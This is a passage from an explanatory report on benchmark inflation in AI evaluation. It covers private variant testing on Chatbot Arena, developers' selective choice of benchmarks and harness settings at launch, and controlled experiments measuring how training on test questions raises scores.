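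*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note written in the Arena's defence, objects to the simulation on this ground. It describes helping developers find their best model as part of a benchmark's job, and counts only the gain from luck as bias. LMArena ran its own simulation, starting from real Arena data, and got a gain of about 11 points from 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each. The best-of-N formula gives roughly 14, so LMArena's figure is believable. The same formula gives about 13 points of luck for Meta's 27 variants with 3,000 votes each, or 22 with 1,000 votes each.

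The two figures measure different things, so both can be correct. Singh and colleagues care about the larger figure because it affects comparisons between companies. In a second simulation, a weaker family of models with several private variants outranked a stronger family with a single submission.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" also reports a test with real models. In March 2025, the researchers entered two copies of Aya Vision 8B, a small Cohere model, without telling the operators that they were identical. One received a rating of 1,069 and the other 1,052, each with a margin of about 21 points, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the margins overlap, so the gap is ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, since two identical models with such margins should differ by about 12 points on average. But a developer that could publish the higher of the two ratings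 would gain about 6 points on average without improving its model, which can move it up a place or two when ratings are close.

The researchers then entered two different versions of a larger model, Aya Vision 32B, both of which had done well in Cohere's internal tests. They received ratings of 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models ranked between them. The gap is about twice its standard error, so some of it is probably real. This suggests that a company can gain more by testing different versions than by resubmitting the same one, though a single pair is weak evidence of how much versions usually differ.

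### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, about three weeks before the audit appeared. In its launch post, which Simon Willison reproduced, Meta said that an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick had scored 1,417 on LMArena. The score ranked second, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, Willison first attributed the ranking to the released model, then added a correction when it turned out that Meta had released a different version.

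Within days, LMArena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made clear that the ranked version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena also published more than 2,000 of that version's battles and added the released Maverick to the site. By 12 April the released model ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), which cautioned that the rating differences between models were often marginal. Meta described the experimental version as "optimized for conversationality", AiNews reported. A Meta executive denied that the company had manipulated its benchmark scores, according to Neowin.

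Meta had tuned the experimental version to please people in conversation, which could explain its rating of 1,417 without best-of-N luck. The rating may have been accurate for that version, but readers took it for the rating of a model they could download. Collecting new votes on the experimental version would not have corrected that mistake.

The case also weakens LMArena's claim, made in its first response to the audit, that it published scores only for the model a company releases (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*). A few weeks before that response, its leaderboard had shown an unreleased Meta model in second place.

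The conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that an unnamed provider tested 27 private variants before one of its models appeared in second place. Nobody has published ratings for the other variants, so it is unclear whether Meta chose the experimental version because of its rating or had already chosen it for other reasons.

Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that Llama 4's "results were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. The article also reports that the team used different models for different benchmarks. If so, Meta combined results that no single model had achieved. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) treats LeCun's remark as an admission of manipulation. The remark comes from a senior insider and fits what Meta had disclosed about the Arena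 rating. But LeCun made it while leaving Meta to start a company and criticising how Meta ran its AI work, so it is weaker evidence than a record of which version was used for each benchmark.

### Why the Arena defends private testing

LMArena argues that private testing shows developers which variant people prefer before they commit to one, so the public gets a better model. It also says users enjoy trying models before anyone else. In another post, LMArena said it is good when early testing and data help models "optimize for millions of people's preferences".

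Its main statistical argument is that a lucky rating does not last. Once a model is public, new users vote on it, and nobody has selected those votes for being favourable. Suppose a variant enters the leaderboard with 3,000 votes and a rating 11 points too high by luck. The excess falls to about 5.5 points on average after another 3,000 votes, and to about 1 after 27,000 more. If the Arena dropped the earlier votes, the expected excess would disappear at once.

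This argument holds for ratings inflated by luck, but the correction can come too late to affect launch publicity. Before the audit, LMArena listed a model once it had 2,000 votes, including those from the private testing period, so its first public rating could be based largely on votes from that period.

Fresh votes also don't correct for voters' preference for style. Willison notes that Arena users tend to favour bulleted lists and answers of a certain length. A developer that tests many variants can learn which style wins, release a model that writes that way, and keep its advantage as new votes come in. LMArena would count this as a better model, while Singh and colleagues would call it overfitting to the Arena. Who is right depends on what the rating is used for. A pleasant style is valuable to someone choosing a chat assistant, but much less so to someone who wants to know how fast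 AI is becoming more capable. LMArena has worked on statistical methods that separate the effect of style from the rest of a rating, which should make ratings more useful for tracking capability.

Willison was more troubled that the losing variants' scores stay hidden. A company whose 21 variants all did well has probably built a strong family of models, while a company with one good result among 21 may have been lucky or found a style that voters like. The public leaderboard looks the same in both cases. Willison asked LMArena about this and found its first replies did not address the point.

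### Who receives the battle data

Private variants also give a company more data, because it sees what Arena users ask in every battle its models play. Singh and colleagues estimated each developer's share of this data from the number of battles its models had played. OpenAI received 20.4% and Google 19.2%, and all proprietary models together received 61.4%. The 83 open-weight models received 29.7%, and the 41 models that the researchers classed as fully open-source received 8.9%.

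LMArena objected that open models accounted for 40.9% of battles and that the researchers had left out open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma. But the audit's figures for open-weight and fully open-source models add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's number, so LMArena and the researchers disagree mainly about which models to call open.

Several of the Arena's choices contributed to the imbalance. One Google or OpenAI model appeared in up to 34% of the battles that the script collected in a single day, while no Reka model exceeded 3.3%. These figures are rough because each rests on only 100 to 200 battles. LMArena confirmed that it showed the best models more often, and said this was to give users a better experience. Access to data also depended on who ran the model. A company that served its own model to the Arena received every prompt sent to it, while a developer whose model ran elsewhere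 could request only 20% of the data from its battles.

The Arena had also almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 public models, although its official list of retired models had only 47 names. These included 80% of proprietary models, 88% of open-weight models and 89% of fully open-source ones. Retirement can distort ratings as well as access to data. Singh and colleagues simulated four models as the mix of prompts gradually changed, and removing one model halfway through changed the final ranking. They did not measure how much retirement had shifted the real leaderboard.

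Old prompts are useful for training because users often repeat them. Among 197,217 conversations with Cohere's models between November 2024 and April 2025, about 20% of prompts in an average month were exact or near duplicates of others, and 7.3% of December's prompts appeared again word for word in January. A company with a large share of one month's prompts can therefore train on some of the prompts that will be used to test its models the next month.

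To see how much such practice might help, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters on three mixtures of data. They kept the amount of training the same and changed only the share of data that came from Arena battles. They compared each version with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, with GPT-4o as the judge. They also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

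| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate against the same opponent rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, a relative gain of 112%. That corresponds to about 200 points on the Arena's rating scale. Singh and colleagues consider the gain a conservative estimate, because they trained only three versions without tuning them and believe that large companies may have five to ten times as much data.

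LMArena replied that the experiment does not measure performance on the Arena, since ArenaHard uses a fixed set of prompts and an AI judge. Singh and colleagues defend the test by noting that its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with the Arena's. This is good evidence that the test predicts Arena rankings for ordinary models, but the test could be less accurate for a model trained on Arena data, which may have learned habits that an AI judge rewards more than people do. The gain among human voters could therefore be much smaller than 200 points.

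The researchers took the flat MMLU scores as a sign that the gain was specific to the Arena, but this is weak evidence, because training a model to answer open-ended prompts better would not necessarily improve its factual knowledge. A stronger test would have used open-ended prompts from people who do not use the Arena. The experiment also does not show whether Google, OpenAI or anyone else trained on their Arena data. Singh and colleagues think it likely because a high ranking is so valuable, but they had no access to the companies' training records.

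### The rules since the audit

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. The table compares them with Arena's policy as of October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

| Recommendation | Arena's rules in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the scores of all variants and allow no withdrawals | Not adopted. Developers receive the results privately and can withdraw a variant during testing |
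| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | Not adopted. The only stated limit is the system's capacity |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | Not adopted. Arena may retire models because of age, availability, or price and score |
| Choose battles so as to reduce uncertainty in the ratings | Changed, but not as proposed. Public models typically have equal chances of appearing, with some adjustments |
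| List every retired model | Adopted in June 2025 |

LMArena also changed how it handles ratings from private tests. In its reply to the audit, it had promised to mark a model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes, but only if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. The rule that LMArena (2025) adopted in September covers every model that was first tested anonymously, regardless of the number of variants. The label now stays until the model has "enough fresh votes", with no number specified. Readers can see from the label that an early score may partly reflect luck, but not how many variants the developer tested.

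Arena has also changed how it counts votes. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* records that since July 2025 the rating calculation has given more weight to rare kinds of battle, to offset the unequal exposure of models. Arena can also leave out early votes, as it did in July 2026 when it recalculated the ratings of Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards.

Arena has largely closed the gap that the Maverick case exposed. Under its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a developer could list a model shortly before general release only by confirming in writing that the tested and released versions were identical. The October rules keep this condition, and the developer must also promise publicly to release the model within two weeks and then keep it available for at least 30 days. If the released version differs, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard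 until it can run a new test. Once Arena starts testing a model that is already public, nobody can stop the test, so the developer cannot hide a disappointing result.

A developer can still test 27 variants and release the one with the highest rating, as Meta could in 2025. The proposed limit of three would reduce how much luck inflates that rating. If each variant had 1,000 votes, luck would add about 9 points on average to the rating of the highest-rated of three equally good variants, compared with 22 points for the highest-rated of 27. But a developer could get around a limit on simultaneous tests by testing three variants one week and another three the next. In the fuller version of their proposal, Singh and colleagues therefore recommend a limit for each model launch.

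Publishing every score would address the selection more directly, though developers may not want competitors to see unfinished models. They may more easily accept a similar proposal from Willison, which would give each leading model a footnote with the number of variants tested and the scores of those the company did not ship. If Arena added the footnote only at release, the variants could stay anonymous during testing.

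### The limits of an outside audit

Singh and colleagues had an advantage over most outsiders because Cohere had models on the site and received data from those models' battles. Even so, their evidence was stronger on how the system worked than on how companies used it. They counted 27 Meta variants, which gave the company many chances to pick a favourable result. To measure how much Meta gained, they would have needed every variant's rating and the date on which Meta chose one.

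Developers could also make their variants harder to count in future audits. Most answers from one Amazon variant, code-named raspberry, withheld its identity, and only three mentioned Amazon. If a company trained its test models never to name their maker, a script like the one in the audit would find the anonymous models but could not attribute them to the company. A low count would then be weak evidence that a company had tested few variants.

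Outsiders could measure the luck in published ratings, without knowing any code names, by checking whether a model's rating tends to be lower on votes cast after its release than on votes cast before. If the Arena is right, the average fall should be no more than about a dozen points for models with a few thousand early votes. The comparison would need to include many models and account for changes in the prompts and opponents.

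The audit would also need each vote and its date. In mid-2025, LMArena promised to release all the votes behind its public leaderboard from July of that year, but its policies since September 2025 commit only to releasing portions of the data.

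## What developers choose to report at launch

When a company launches a model, it usually publishes benchmark scores, and it decides which benchmarks to include and how to run them. Launch announcements are public, unlike private tests on Chatbot Arena, so researchers can count what they contain and compare companies' choices.

### Which benchmarks the announcements name

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) examined 139 model releases from 2025 by 11 developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek. It covered press releases and company blog posts but not model cards, the more technical documents that often accompany a release. Developers named at least one benchmark in these materials for 112 of the 139 model releases.

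The researchers recorded all 231 benchmarks named in the announcements. They merged variants of a benchmark unless the test worked differently, and counted different sizes of one model as a single release. Of the 231 benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) were each used by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) each appeared in only one release. The most common benchmark, a set of competition mathematics problems called AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements, the tenth most common in 24.5%, and the fifteenth in 16.0%.

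These figures make comparison look somewhat harder than it is. An obscure benchmark counts as much as AIME 2025 toward the 63.2% figure, although readers see AIME 2025 far more often. About three-quarters of the announcements named at least one of five popular tests of general knowledge and reasoning. A developer may also publish competitors' scores on a benchmark that those competitors never mention.

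Some of the fragmentation comes from developers writing their own tests, which lets them choose tasks that suit their models. Baack and colleagues found 36 benchmarks that a developer had fully or partly created and used on its own models, and OpenAI highlighted ten of its own. But even if no other company used any of the 36, they would make up only a quarter of the 146 single-developer benchmarks.

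Developers also disagree about what a benchmark measures. LiveCodeBench tests programming, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as a coding benchmark. Others listed it under reasoning or agent skills, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

Baack and colleagues conclude that developers use benchmarks more as "flexible narrative devices" than as standard measurements. Their data show that developers have a lot of freedom in what they report, but not how often they use it to hide weak results, because nobody outside a company knows which tests it ran and left out.

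That freedom could shift a reported comparison by a few points. Suppose two models are equally good overall, but the gap between their scores varies across benchmarks through chance or specialisation, with a standard deviation of three points. If one developer runs 20 benchmarks and publishes only the ten most favourable comparisons, its model will lead by about 2.3 points on average across the published benchmarks.

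### The settings behind a score

A developer can also choose the settings for each benchmark it reports. On SWE-bench Verified, a model has to fix 500 real problems in open-source Python software. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15.

Epoch AI sees two legitimate ways to choose a harness. A standard harness is enough for comparing models, while a leading product such as Claude Code better shows the most a model can do. A table that mixes the two is misleading.

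Prompts matter less on simple tests. Epoch ran OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond with different prompts and temperatures, which control how random a model's answers are. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but with only 198 questions the differences were not statistically significant. A developer could still run several settings and publish the 80%. There is little sign that developers do so on this benchmark. Epoch now finds that their GPQA Diamond scores match those from independent runs, despite the ten-point gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

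The way a tester connects to a model can also affect its score. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported a difference of 23 points on tau-bench, a test of customer service agents, between its own programming interface and the standard one. Independent testers of open-weight models often rely on outside hosting companies, some of which cut answers short or return errors. In one case, an intermediary service did not correctly pass the requested reasoning level to the host, so all three levels performed the same. A developer's score can therefore be higher than an independent one because the independent test went wrong.

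Developers have used different sets of tasks under the same benchmark name. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that OpenAI ran GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks and Anthropic ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, though Anthropic later used all 500. A model that scored 75.0% on the full test and failed all 23 tasks missing from OpenAI's set would score 78.6% on that set. The real effect was probably much smaller. Epoch excludes 16 tasks that do not run reliably on its computers, and leaving them out changes GPT-5 Mini's score on a public leaderboard by only 0.1 points.

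### The launch of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 40 rows of scores for the model, its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, three Claude models from Anthropic, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Only OpenAI's models have scores in 13 of the 40 rows, and Claude Fable 5.1, then Anthropic's newest model, has scores in 17 of the 40.

OpenAI states that its scores are "the maximum at any effort", meaning the best result across reasoning levels. By contrast, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June, it generally ran the model at maximum effort, averaged five trials, and copied competitors' scores from their own documents, according to Digital Applied (2026). OpenAI describes further differences on particular benchmarks in its footnotes.

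| Benchmark | Setting | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 | Astra received an extra message asking for clean code that follows the project's conventions | Helps Astra |
| ExploitGym, a test of writing software exploits | OpenAI removed the six-hour limit for its own models | Helps OpenAI's models, but only slightly according to OpenAI |
| ExploitGym | Scores listed for Claude Fable come from Mythos, a version with fewer safeguards | Helps Anthropic |
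| OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use | Claude has scores from the official settings, not from Anthropic's modified tasks and grading | Unclear |
| HealthBench Professional | OpenAI ran the Claude models itself, and Claude Opus 5 stepped in when Fable 5.1 refused | Unclear |

The harness made a far larger difference on ARC-AGI-3, in which a model must work out the rules of unfamiliar games. ARC Prize, which makes the benchmark, tested Astra in two harnesses and published every result in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard harness gives every model the same simple interface, and the model writes notes to carry forward. The other harness uses features that OpenAI built for its models to keep the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condense long conversations.

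| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI's table gives 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, so the fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%. That is still a very large improvement, but it is 37 points smaller than the one in OpenAI's table. A footnote discloses that Astra used OpenAI's own harness but doesn't mention that Sol did not. TNW also reports that Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2%, cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia, so much of Astra's apparent lead over Opus 5 may also come from the harness.

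Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* advises readers to believe large gaps between models and to be wary of small ones. That advice is sensible for a test such as GPQA Diamond, but on benchmarks where a model takes many steps, even a 30-point gap may be uninformative unless the reader knows which harness each model used.

*OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compared archived copies of the Astra launch page and found that some scores changed after publication. Astra's rate on an internal hallucination test went from 4.2% to 2% within hours, then returned to 4.2%. Claude Fable 5.1's score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath fell from 87.8% to 78% and rose to 83%, and OpenAI's page later showed 87.8% again. Before the launch, a draft for journalists had given Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, which is ARC Prize's result at maximum effort, so OpenAI probably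 switched to the better result at high effort, as its rule allows.

OpenAI told Forlini that it had made corrections to reflect the performance available to users. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy raised the possibility that companies rerun tests under different conditions to get better numbers. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, considered late changes normal because the model version, harness and grading often change in the days before a launch. OpenAI's changes fit Chen's explanation at least as well as Reuel and Hardy's. Several were later reversed, and some helped competitors, including higher scores for two Claude models on HealthBench Professional. Even so, people who read the page on the first evening saw several comparisons that were too favourable to Astra.

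OpenAI also published results that were bad for Astra. In five of the 27 rows that include competitors, at least one competitor did better than Astra. On Humanity's Last Exam with tools, Astra scored 57.2% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, Astra was only 0.3 points above Sol and behind all three Claude models.

xAI went further when it launched Grok 4.6 in August 2026. As onyxdigital (2026), in *The table was honest*, found, competitors had the best score on seven of the ten benchmarks in its table. These launches make it hard to believe that developers publish only wins, though a company that admits some losses may still leave out others.

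### How reported scores enter an index

The effect of these choices on an index depends on where its maintainers get their scores.

| Index or ranking | Source of the scores | If the developer publishes no score |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Artificial Analysis runs all nine evaluations | Nothing changes |
| Dashboard of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) | For SWE-Bench Pro, CAIS runs every model in one harness | Nothing changes |
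| Epoch Capabilities Index | Epoch's own runs, outside leaderboards, and developers' reports for 14 older benchmarks | The fit ignores the benchmark unless Epoch or a leaderboard supplies a score |
| SWE-bench Verified ranking on LLM Stats | Almost entirely developers' own reports | The ranking has no score to list |

In June 2026, Digital Applied counted 99 self-reported scores among the 100 entries in the LLM Stats ranking. LLM Stats also publishes *Coding claims vs hard evidence*, which compares developers' claims with independent results and marks models that lack one or both. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains that CAIS avoids developers' own harnesses to keep its comparison fair.

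Very little of the Astra table could enter the ECI based only on OpenAI's own reporting. Nine of its benchmarks are also in the ECI, but Epoch AI runs two of them itself and takes the other seven from outside leaderboards. ARC-AGI-3 was not on Epoch's list, so the 99.9% score would not count. If Epoch added the benchmark and applied its highest-score rule to harnesses as well as reasoning effort, it would reproduce the uneven comparison between Astra and Sol. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* describes an alternative to the ECI that treats each effort level as a separate test-taker. This would stop a developer from combining the best results of different effort levels, but not from choosing a favourable harness.

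A developer's published score can also influence tests run by others. Epoch AI describes how evaluators of open-weight models try different hosting companies until they can reproduce a known score. This is a reasonable way to find technical faults, but evaluators have more reason to look for a fault when their result is below the developer's figure than when it is above. An inflated figure could therefore raise independent results.

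Even when an evaluator runs every test in-house, the score may reflect more than one model. When safety filters flag a question sent to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic sometimes sends it to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 instead. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 with this fallback in place and found that it affected about 8% of tasks in the Intelligence Index, mostly scientific questions. The resulting score therefore measures what customers get rather than Fable 5 alone.

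Withholding a weak score can raise a model's ECI. But Epoch requires at least four scores, which can keep small developers' models out of the index however good their results are.

### Innocent reasons for a missing score

Benchmarks become less useful over time. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that the benchmark was increasingly contaminated and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Index makers replace old tests for similar reasons. When Artificial Analysis introduced version 4.0 of its index with harder evaluations, the top scores fell from 73 to 50 or below, according to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*.

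Wear explains why developers abandon old benchmarks, but not always which new ones they choose. About six months after recommending SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI left it out of the Astra table and gave no reason there. Perhaps it had found better tests, since the table includes several newer coding benchmarks. Developers also sometimes keep reporting a test after flaws are found in it. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers it checked in Humanity's Last Exam conflicted with published research. More than 60% of developers' mentions of the benchmark that year came after this report.

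Developers may also report different benchmarks because their models have different purposes. The survey by Baack and colleagues covered models that generate images, audio or video as well as text, and a mathematics score would be irrelevant to a video generator. This explanation is weaker for general assistants such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, whose makers advertise them for much the same work.

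OpenAI left Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 out of three biology and chemistry benchmarks because the models refused most of the questions, so the tests could not produce a useful result. That is a good reason, but it does not explain why Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash are missing from the same rows. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that some outside evaluators caused gaps in Fable 5's results by withholding private questions, because Anthropic required users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days.

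Cost matters most for tests with many steps. ARC Prize's 12 results for Astra cost between about $17,000 and $50,000 each, or roughly $360,000 in total. An academic group could not easily afford that, and Epoch AI relies on outside results partly because some benchmarks are too expensive for it to run. A large developer can afford to test its own flagship model, so cost better explains missing scores for competitors' models or small models than for the flagship. It also doesn't explain well why a developer would omit a cheap test such as GPQA Diamond.

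### Distinguishing choice from neglect

A missing score is only weak evidence of a bad result, and it is weaker still when the developer ran few of the available tests. Suppose a model would trail its main competitor on half of all benchmarks. Its developer runs 80% of them, publishes every favourable result and withholds half of the unfavourable ones. The model would then trail on 75% of the benchmarks with missing scores. If the developer ran only 40% of the benchmarks, that share would be 57%, close to the 50% for all benchmarks.

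Successive launches offer better evidence of why a benchmark is missing than a single table does. If a company reports a benchmark for three models and drops it when the fourth does worse, it probably dropped the benchmark because of the result. If several companies drop it at about the same time, after most models have reached 95%, the more likely reason is that it no longer separates the models. A survey like that of Baack and colleagues could test this if it covered several years and recorded scores as well as benchmark names. It should also include model cards, because a developer that leaves a weak score out of its announcement but prints it in the model card has chosen what to emphasise without hiding the result.

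Independent testers can run the benchmarks that developers leave out. If the missing scores are lower than the models' other results predict, across many models, neglect is an unlikely explanation for the omissions (Epoch has made a comparison of this kind). The testers would need to use the same harness for reported and unreported benchmarks. Otherwise, a developer's published scores could look selected only because its settings were better tuned.

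A company's own dated list of every test run, with settings and scores, would show whether staff had seen a particular result before they left it out. But a company could also skip a benchmark because it expects its model to do badly, and its records might not reveal this unless they include a list of the tests planned in advance.

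## Experiments that train models on test questions or similar tasks

Most developers keep their training data secret, so outsiders can rarely tell whether a model was trained on a benchmark's questions. Even proof that it was would not show how much this raised its score (*LeakScale*, 2026), because a question can appear in the training data without changing the model's answer. Researchers therefore deliberately train one model on data that includes test questions and another on data that doesn't, then compare their scores.

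### Exact copies in pretraining

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. For *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) pretrained models with up to 1.6 billion parameters on text into which they had inserted questions from seven benchmarks, along with the correct answers. They included some questions 4 times and others up to 144 times, and left out 10,000 entirely. To get a question right on these benchmarks, a model only has to rate the correct answer as more likely than the wrong ones.

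The models in the table trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. This ratio, called Chinchilla-optimal after a DeepMind model, makes the best use of a fixed amount of computation.

| Parameters | Questions never seen | Seen 4 times | Seen 12 times | Seen 144 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
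| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

Four copies of the test questions added about 6 points for the smallest model and 16 for the largest. Such gains take very little leaked text, since one copy of 10,000 questions makes up about 0.003% of the text that the 774-million-parameter model trained on. Bordt and colleagues suggest that a single copy could add as much as 3 points, although in their trial runs the gain was often one or two points, too small to distinguish from chance.

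Larger models memorise more from the same text. When every model trained on 7 billion tokens, four copies of the test questions added 5 points at 124 million parameters and 20 points at 1.6 billion. Training on more text reduces this gain. Twelve copies added 18 points to the smallest model's score when it trained on twice the Chinchilla amount of text, but had no measurable effect at 15 times the Chinchilla amount.

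Memorisation takes many more copies when a model has to write out a solution. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on text with up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which has 5,000 competition problems. With ten copies or fewer, the models scored about the same as models trained without the test set. At around 100 copies, scores jumped almost to the maximum. Bordt's model of about the same size had gained 11 points from only four copies. MATH probably takes more copies because models this small can solve almost none of its problems themselves, so they have to reproduce a memorised solution without error. For the largest model, 100 copies would make up about 2% of the training text, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

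These gains came from memorised wording. When Schaeffer and colleagues rephrased the problems or changed the numbers, accuracy fell to practically zero, even for models trained on the test set 316 times. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1, which makes answers more random, roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models but cut those of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40.

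Contamination also inflates scores on translation benchmarks. In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1 and 8 billion parameters on data that included test sentences and their translations. Scores rose by up to 30 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a reference translation, and the larger model gained 2.5 times as much as the smaller one. Adding only the original sentences, or only the translations, had a smaller and less consistent effect.

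### How later training erases the gain

Further training on new text can remove the advantage a model gains from training on test questions. Bordt and colleagues inserted test questions early in the training of a 124-million-parameter model. After another 2.5 billion tokens of clean text, the model still did better on those questions than on questions that weren't in its training data. After 12.5 billion, the advantage had disappeared, even for questions that had appeared 144 times.

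They found the same pattern in OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They added four copies of the questions from four benchmarks to the training data of a partly trained version, which raised its average score by 17 points. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain was gone. Scores on two of the benchmarks were still inflated by about two points, with no measurable inflation on the other two.

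*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment with small models and also found forgetting. However, questions inserted 144 times still had a significant effect after a similar amount of further training, so forgetting may be incomplete when questions are repeated many times.

Forgetting also depends on the later text being new. When Bordt and colleagues trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, part of the advantage remained. Copies spread evenly through training left a stronger effect than copies clustered near the beginning or end. This matters for popular benchmarks, because copies on many websites would probably be spread through the training data.

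To estimate forgetting in models they could not afford to retrain, Bordt and colleagues used weight decay, a setting that shrinks a model's parameters slightly at every step. If γ_i is the learning rate at step i and λ is the strength of the decay, the direct contribution of an update made at step t₁ has shrunk by step t₂ to the fraction

w = (1 − γ_{t₁+1}λ)(1 − γ_{t₁+2}λ) … (1 − γ_{t₂}λ)

In their experiments, models forgot test questions faster than this fraction fell. By this measure, OLMo-7B has probably forgotten the data from the first 40% of its training, and Llama 3 405B, Meta's largest model of 2024, has probably forgotten the data from the first 10%. Both figures are rough estimates, and they could be too low because real forgetting is faster. They also don't show whether Llama 3 405B has forgotten test questions that appeared in the other 90% of its training.

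### Contamination before and during reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers usually train a model further through supervised fine-tuning, where it learns to imitate good answers, and reinforcement learning, where it produces its own answers and rewards make the better ones more likely.

Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, found that post-training can bring back an advantage from contamination that seemed to have disappeared. They continued the pretraining of four models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters for 25 billion tokens. To contaminate a model, they added five copies of the test questions from GSM8K (grade-school math word problems) and MBPP (basic Python exercises) to the first 2 billion tokens. By the end of this pretraining, the contaminated models scored about the same as clean ones. They then trained both groups on clean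 questions from the benchmarks' official training sets. In nearly every case, the contaminated models moved ahead again, by 2 to 4 points.

Each of these gaps is uncertain. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so the margin of error on a difference between two models is three to four points by Kocyigit and Yildirim's formula. Their margins also leave out random variation between training runs. The main evidence is that the gap is in the same direction for almost every model and on both benchmarks.

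The contaminated models' advantage depended on the kind of later training. After supervised fine-tuning, they had an advantage only on the leaked benchmarks. After reinforcement learning, they were also slightly ahead on two related benchmarks, GSMPlus and HumanEval. Kocyigit and Yildirim take this as a sign that the models had learned something general. The HumanEval result is better evidence for this because HumanEval is a separate set of programming problems. GSMPlus consists of edited GSM8K questions, so a model might benefit from remembering the originals.

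Fine-tuning does not always restore memorised answers. In the MATH experiment, Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned contaminated models on the benchmark's training problems. Models that had been trained on more than ten copies of the test set before fine-tuning became worse at predicting the test solutions, apparently because fine-tuning erased the memorised text faster than it improved the models' mathematical ability.

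Developers can also contaminate a model after pretraining. For *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters on half the questions from six science and mathematics benchmarks, with worked answers from a stronger model. Its average score was 8.8 points higher than after fine-tuning without those questions. Using the leaked questions only in reinforcement learning made no significant difference. This is plausible, since the reward depends on whether the model's answer is right and does not give it a solution to copy. But the reinforcement learning was brief, so a longer run could have a larger effect.

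### Reworded and translated questions

Developers usually look for contamination by searching their training data for long stretches of text that also appear in a benchmark. OpenAI's filter for GPT-3 looked for 13 matching words in a row. A reworded question can pass such a filter and still teach a model the answer.

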